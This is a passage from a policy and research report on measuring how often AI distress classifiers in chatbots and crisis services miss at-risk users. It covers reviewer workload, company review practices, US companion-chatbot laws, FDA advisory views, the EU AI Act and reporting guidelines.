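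The best measurement of how alerts affect trained staff comes from a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). Software listened to emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. When it detected a likely arrest, the trial randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The researchers later checked a national registry to see which patients had had an arrest.

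| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the other 22 arrests and spotted the 296 they did recognise about 20 seconds sooner. The software was more sensitive than the dispatchers across all the calls it processed (85.0% against 77.5%), but showing them its alerts made little difference.

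The trial doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. There was also little room for improvement, because dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests. The alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, which is less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned the trial to detect.

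Of the 2,581 alerts assigned to be shown, 2,122 (82%) were false. The alerts averaged only about five a day for the whole dispatch centre, so dispatchers may have distrusted them because most were wrong rather than because frequent alerts caused fatigue. The results don't show why dispatchers held back. Blomberg and colleagues suggest that further training might help.

The main comparison excluded false alerts, so it can't measure automation bias, but the same data could. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response to about 65% of the calls with false alerts, but the article doesn't separate calls where they saw the alert from calls where it was hidden. If the rate was higher when the alert was visible, some dispatchers were probably accepting the software's mistakes. A company could similarly test reviewers of distress flags by hiding the classifier's verdict on randomly chosen cases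 and comparing the decisions. Including some unflagged conversations would also show whether reviewers become less careful when they see that the software didn't flag anything.

### When there are more flags than reviewers can read

In the Ash audit, automated flagging produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with. In September, one flag from the judge model's four assessments was enough to send a conversation to review, and the psychologists had 276 to read. For December, Stamatis and colleagues required three flags, which reduced the number to 68. If two people each spend five minutes on a conversation, the workload fell from about 46 hours to 11.

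The September results give some reassurance about this change. Of the 576 conversations that the judge flagged, 318 had only one or two flags, and none of these was found to be a failure, meaning that an at-risk user received no crisis resources. All three known failures had at least three flags, so the stricter rule would have caught them too. Stamatis and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 0.94% for failures among the 318, but that is a share of borderline conversations, many of which probably involved nobody at risk. The psychologists read only 276 conversations in total, so they never saw at least 42 of the 318. Those conversations count as safe because the classifier had flagged them and so should have triggered a banner.

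A service can estimate its workload before it launches a classifier. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* recommends telling staff how many extra reviews to expect each week, and first testing the model on consecutive calls as they arrive. The expected number is:

reviews = conversations × [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At 100,000 conversations a week, the classifier from the earlier example produces 2,880 reviews. If its specificity is 97% instead of 98%, the number rises to 3,870, which adds more than 80 hours of reading a week at five minutes per review. A team that can't spare those hours has to review faster, let a queue build up or raise the threshold, and each of these can leave an at-risk user without timely help.

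### Who checks the alerts at three companies

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains that when ChatGPT's software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. The company would rather send some false alarms than fail to alert parents, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025).

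The announcement of Trusted Contact, the similar feature for adults, doesn't report how often reviewers meet the one-hour target. It also gives no error rates, although OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the person is experiencing. OpenAI could easily publish the share of flags that reviewers reject, which would show how many false alarms they prevent.

Two smaller services, Cerebral and Supportiv, have published more. At Cerebral, crisis specialists checked every flag before anyone contacted the patient. Supportiv, a US company, runs anonymous group chats in which people with similar problems support each other. A trained moderator leads each chat, and software alerts the moderator to possible suicidal thoughts. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) analysed 169,181 of these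 chats from 2024.

| Service | Who checks a flag | Speed | Accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Trusted Contact | Small trained team | Target of under one hour | None in the announcement |
| Cerebral | Crisis specialists | Daily median of 8–13 minutes from message to triage | 66% of flags correct |
| Supportiv | Moderator already in the chat | Average of 71 seconds from alert to follow-up | 90.3% agreement between software and people |

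Supportiv's moderators can ask a user, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?", which a reviewer with only a transcript can't do. If the user says yes or can't confirm being safe, the screen switches to a list of crisis services that the user can reach with one click. Moderators can also start this process without an alert.

The software flagged suicidal thoughts before the moderator did in 81% of cases where the user was in immediate danger and 78% of the others. It wasn't first in roughly a fifth of cases, which is a good reason to have someone read the unflagged messages too. The final labels came from the moderators' judgement, so the figures may leave out users whom both the moderators and the software missed. Shukla and colleagues, who reported the figures, are all current or former Supportiv employees.

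Direct contact may also help in itself. Teismann and colleagues report that many suicidal patients want to talk with someone in detail about their thoughts. They cite an initial study in which inviting patients to tell the story of their crisis was associated with a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than a standard risk assessment. They also note that England's self-harm guideline tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to decide who should be offered treatment. Reviewers of chatbot flags could likewise focus on what users need rather than on predicting whether they will attempt suicide.

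### Privacy and the strain on reviewers

Human review means a stranger may read something the user has told nobody else. In the 100,000-conversation example, reviewers who check every flag read the conversations of 1,980 people who were not at risk. Random audits intrude on more people for each at-risk user they find, since about 99 of every 100 conversations involve nobody at risk.

Companies can limit the intrusion on users' privacy, but each method has a drawback. The Ash audit used only de-identified conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research, and these people may differ from other users in how distressed they are or how openly they write. Supportiv collects no identifying information, which protects users but means its moderators can't send help to someone's home. Trusted Contact doesn't show the chat to the friend or relative, who therefore has less information.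 In an earlier post, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

Evidence about strain comes mostly from clinicians whose own patients have died, and reviewers who never meet the user may react differently. In *The impact of patient death and suicide on mental health professionals*, most respondents felt at least moderately responsible for preventing suicide. Of the 83 who had lost a patient to suicide, 27% were not at all familiar with the procedures that follow such a death.

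Many clinicians also believe suicide is more predictable than the research suggests. In *The impact of patients suicide on the mental health of psychotherapists*, 73.5% of respondents considered suicides partly predictable, and only 7.7% thought they were not predictable at all. When asked about the patient suicide that had distressed them most, 32.5% judged it had not been predictable at all. Reviewers who think their job is to foresee suicide may blame themselves for deaths nobody could have predicted. Asking them only to recognise distress and arrange help would be fairer and more realistic.

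### What three kinds of review find and cost

The next table compares three ways to use reviewers, again with 100,000 conversations, 1,000 at-risk users and a classifier that flags 900 of them. Reading a conversation takes one reviewer five minutes. The wage, excluding overheads, is $25.82 an hour, the US median for mental health counsellors that Holley and colleagues used. For now, the table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

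| | Read everything | Read flags only | Read flags and 3,000 unflagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 8,333 hours | 240 hours | 490 hours |
| Wages | about $215,000 | about $6,200 | about $12,700 |
| At-risk users found | 1,000 | 900 | about 920 |
| Can it remove false alarms? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it estimate the classifier's misses? | Yes, by a full count | No | Yes, with a margin of error |

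The third column uses the stratified sample described earlier. This approach costs about twice as much as reading flags alone and finds few additional people. Its main benefit is showing how many users the classifier misses and how those users express distress, so developers can correct the problem.

Human error weakens the case for having reviewers read everything. If they miss one in ten of the 1,000 at-risk users, they find 900, no more than the classifier does, and reading everything costs about 35 times as much as reading only what the classifier flags. But reviewers and the classifier may find different people, in which case using both would catch more than either alone.

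Having people review every text is more practical when the texts are short. The experts in the journal study took an average of 20.7 seconds per entry. At that speed, 100,000 entries would take 575 hours and cost about $15,000, while the cheapest model in the study would process them for less than a dollar. Services such as Cerebral, whose staff have to read patients' messages anyway, can get a second check for little extra money if the staff know what to look for.

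If reviewers read a sample of unflagged conversations on the day they take place, they may still be able to help users the classifier missed. An audit done months later, or on de-identified conversations as the Ash audit was, can improve the classifier for future users, but reviewers can't reach the people whose conversations they read.

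## What laws, regulators and reporting guidelines require

The chatbot laws of California and New York require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Neither law requires a company to find out how many of those users it misses, so a company can comply without ever reading an unflagged conversation.

### State laws on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and publish its details. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service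 if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law does not define. From 1 July 2027, they must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The report may include nothing else, so a company that had measured its miss rate would have to publish that figure elsewhere.

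The number of referrals doesn't show what share of at-risk users a system missed. Suppose two companies each handle 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of which involve a user at risk.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users referred | 900 | 600 |
| Other users referred | 1,980 | 2,280 |
| Referrals reported | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| At-risk users missed | 100 | 400 |

Both companies would report the same referral figure, although company B missed four times as many people. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular audits by an independent third party and a count of how often operators detected suicidal ideation, but the California Legislature left both out of the final law. The count, like the referral figure, would have omitted the users whom operators missed, but an auditor might have looked for them.

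New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Under the New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), operators must make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and must refer users who express either to a crisis service. The law doesn't specify a detection method or require operators to report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law covers fewer products than California's, because a chatbot counts as a companion only if it remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a personal dialogue.

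Many more states passed companion bot laws in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 states with such laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Two of those nine, Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) and Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington Legislature, 2026), build on California's approach.

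| Law | In force | How operators must detect risk | What they must report | Must they report misses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | "Reasonable efforts" | Nothing | No |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | "Evidence-based methods" | Referrals and protocols, to the state | No |
| Oregon | January 2027 | "Evidence-based methods" | Referrals and protocols, to the public | No |
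| Washington | January 2027 | "Reasonable methods" | Referrals and protocols, to the public | No |

Oregon's law also requires operators to draw on clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington's law requires operators to look for eating disorders as a form of self-harm, and allows either a person or software to make the referral.

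Connecticut's governor signed a law in mid-2026 that directs companies to monitor their chatbots for suicidal ideation, according to MLex's *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that this law, too, calls for "evidence-based methods" of detection.

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. Operators will have to assess the risks to children before they release new products (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). The law is part of a package that also limits children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The governor also signed two bills that set standards for third-party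 audits of AI systems (MLex, 2026, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*). To find distressed or confused users whom a system missed, auditors will have to read conversations that nobody flagged. In October, New York also banned certain chatbot behaviour with children (ABC News, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### What "evidence-based" detection could mean

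Regulators or courts could decide that a method isn't evidence-based until someone has tested its sensitivity, which would make "evidence-based methods" a requirement to measure missed cases. A company could equally argue that it complies because it took its list of warning signs from published research. Hanson, in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, warns that operators don't know which standard regulators will accept. She knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. Prediction is too strict a standard, since the laws concern what users express, and recognising a disclosure is much easier than predicting an attempt.

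Hanson also argues that missed cases will make it hard for operators to file accurate reports. But the reports count only the referrals that operators made, so they can be accurate even when operators miss cases. A reader might wrongly take a low count as a sign that few users are in distress.

Washington and Connecticut restrict how companies process health information that they infer about a person, including a flag for suicide risk. Checking for users the system missed adds to the privacy risk, because the company has to keep some unflagged conversations and show them to clinicians. If the company deletes those conversations quickly, it protects its users' privacy but can't count the people it missed.

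### When a flagging tool is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces stricter rules for medical devices in the United States. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate, cure or prevent a disease or other condition. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) adds that the agency can infer this intention from a company's statements, the product's design or how the company distributes it.

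The same classifier can therefore be a medical device in one product and not in another. It is probably a device when a company sells it to hospitals to assess patients' suicide risk. A general-purpose chatbot that uses it to show a helpline banner probably isn't one, because its maker doesn't offer the chatbot as a way to assess or treat a psychiatric condition. Mental health chatbots are harder to classify. Their makers often describe them as wellness products, and the law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. But if a chatbot's design suggests a medical purpose, it may still be a device despite a disclaimer. The law also excludes some software that gives clinicians recommendations they can check for themselves.

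Even when software counts as a medical device, the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low, as with an app that offers a "skill of the day" to psychiatric patients who feel anxious. Moderate-risk and high-risk devices generally need a review before sale, and the FDA can require clinical data for a particular type of device. It could therefore require the maker of a suicide-risk classifier to report its miss rate, but no general rule sets a maximum. After a device goes on sale, manufacturers must report certain adverse events, which could reveal individual missed crises but not the share of at-risk users missed.

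By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health.

### What the FDA's advisers said about missed crises

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI for mental health. Its chair excluded general-purpose chatbots from the discussion. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical product, a language model that doctors would prescribe as therapy for adults with major depression.

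FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists "false-negative rates for safety events" among the evidence that members wanted before such a product goes on sale. This is the clearest official request for a miss rate in any of the American documents discussed here, but it is advice and does not bind the FDA or any company. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) has weaker wording, recommending that statistical analyses include "consideration of false negatives".

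The FDA then asked about an over-the-counter version that would diagnose depression by itself. Members considered this much riskier. Diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidality, and according to the FDA minutes, current AI systems cannot do these reliably. The minutes give no error rates to support that judgement. That judgement fits the evidence on indirect expressions of distress better than the evidence on explicit ones, which newer models usually recognise.

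Members also wanted a way to stop the treatment or bring in a person when the software is uncertain or detects high risk. For the prescription version, they suggested that patient and doctor agree in advance on what to do if symptoms worsen, and that the app include a one-tap button to get help. The button would help only patients who recognise that they need help and are willing to press it. Escalation triggered by the software's uncertainty would miss cases that the software misjudges with high confidence.

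A committee member asked how to stop companies from using too few people to meet a requirement for human involvement. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI brings in licensed counsellors when a user may be at risk, replied that the rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users.

### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as facial images or voice recordings.

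Text-only systems appear to fall outside the ban. Its wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines read it together with the definition of emotion recognition systems, which does. The guidelines treat inferring emotions from the content of a text as permitted, but inferring them from the way a person types as prohibited. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban. On the Commission's reading, a European school could scan pupils' messages for signs of self-harm without breaching the ban, though data protection law would still apply. Using cameras to detect distress in pupils' faces would need to qualify for the exception.

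The exception is narrow. According to the guidelines, it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress, or software meant to detect burnout or depression at work or school. Drowsiness warnings for drivers are a separate matter, because the Act's preamble classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The preamble's examples of emotions include surprise and embarrassment but not confusion, so it is less clear whether classroom software meant to detect puzzled faces counts as emotion recognition.

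Where the Act does not ban emotion recognition, it classes it as high-risk. Software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients is also high-risk, and this category could include some text-based crisis services. Providers of high-risk systems must state the system's accuracy and the measures they used, but they can choose those measures, so they could report overall accuracy and leave out sensitivity. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The postponement would not affect the ban.

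### What the reporting guidelines ask of researchers

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a scientific article should contain. Researchers write them, and many journals ask authors to follow them, but they have no legal force. Three can apply to research on distress flags, depending on the study.

STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a test with a reference standard. Researchers should report how they selected cases, chose the threshold, and handled cases without a reference-standard result. They should also include a table comparing the software's results with the reference standard, from which readers can calculate the miss rate. The AI-specific items include the source and labelling of the data, and whether the software works equally well for different groups.

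TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that estimate the probability of a condition or a future event. Its 27 items include calibration, performance in important subgroups, and any steps the researchers took to correct for rare outcomes. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early trials of AI decision support in live clinical use. Researchers who follow it report how the software changed staff's work, how often staff agreed with it, what errors occurred and whether patients came to harm.

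All three guidelines are relevant to the study by Swaminathan and colleagues of Cerebral's crisis message detector, a probability model tested in live use. STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI appeared after the study, so the next table shows what a reader can learn from the article, not whether the study broke any rules.

| What the guideline asks for | Guideline | In the Cerebral article |
|---|---|---|
| How and when researchers selected cases | STARD-AI | Met: all patient messages in October 2022 |
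| The threshold and the reason for it | STARD-AI | Partly met: the stated threshold of 0.01 doesn't fit the published scores |
| Treatment of cases without a reference-standard result | STARD-AI | Met: the researchers presumed that unflagged messages were safe unless staff reported them |
| Software's results set against the reference standard | STARD-AI | Partly met: the known misses number 17 in one place and appear to be higher in another |
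| Confidence intervals | STARD-AI, TRIPOD+AI | Met |
| Calibration | TRIPOD+AI | Met |
| Staff's agreement with the software | DECIDE-AI | Met: specialists confirmed 66% of flags |
| Harm to patients | DECIDE-AI | Missing: the study did not measure suicide attempts or hospital admissions |

The article in the third row satisfies the reporting item by disclosing how it treated unflagged messages, but its sensitivity estimate is still subject to verification bias. A reporting guideline can help readers notice this problem, but fixing it requires checking the unflagged messages.

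### Whether independent testing should be mandatory

At the FDA meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen called for rigorous trials before any AI therapy tool goes on sale. He argued that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and that companies may then use its approval to defend themselves against people they have harmed. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, objected to lighter rules for wellness products because a vulnerable user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis. Ramaswamy and colleagues also called for evaluation before release after they found the gaps in ChatGPT Health's crisis banner.

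Celi and Hilel, two speakers from MIT, doubted that a single review could work for software that changes constantly. They wanted the FDA to make companies give independent researchers access to their models, so the researchers could simulate crises and repeat the tests after each update. Independent testing would address one weakness of the published evidence, which is that much of it comes from the companies that make the classifiers. But simulated crises can't show how many real users a system misses.

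The case against strict rules came mainly from people who build these products. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the committee that people are turning to generative AI because of unmet need, that well-designed wellness products such as Ash carry little risk, and that existing rules cover the main dangers. The heads of two other companies, Kintsugi and CooperSoft, said that long reviews and high costs hold back small firms. All three have a financial interest, but the delay they describe could also harm users. If a chatbot already has millions of users, its old classifier will keep missing people while a better one awaits approval.

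Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who led the development of the therapy chatbot Therabot, proposed that developers test their own systems continuously while the FDA audits the process. In its testimony *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, favours clear, objective requirements for specific product features, with some protection for companies that comply in good faith.

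The argument about delay applies to approval before release. It is much weaker against a requirement to sample unflagged conversations after release and publish the result, because the product could already be in use. At the reading speed and wage used earlier, checking the 6,000 random conversations needed to rule out a 5% miss rate at 1% prevalence would cost about $13,000, and checking the 40,000 needed at 0.15% prevalence about $86,000. Large companies could afford this. A small company might not have enough conversations to sample, so a regulator could let it pool results over several years or report a wider margin of error.
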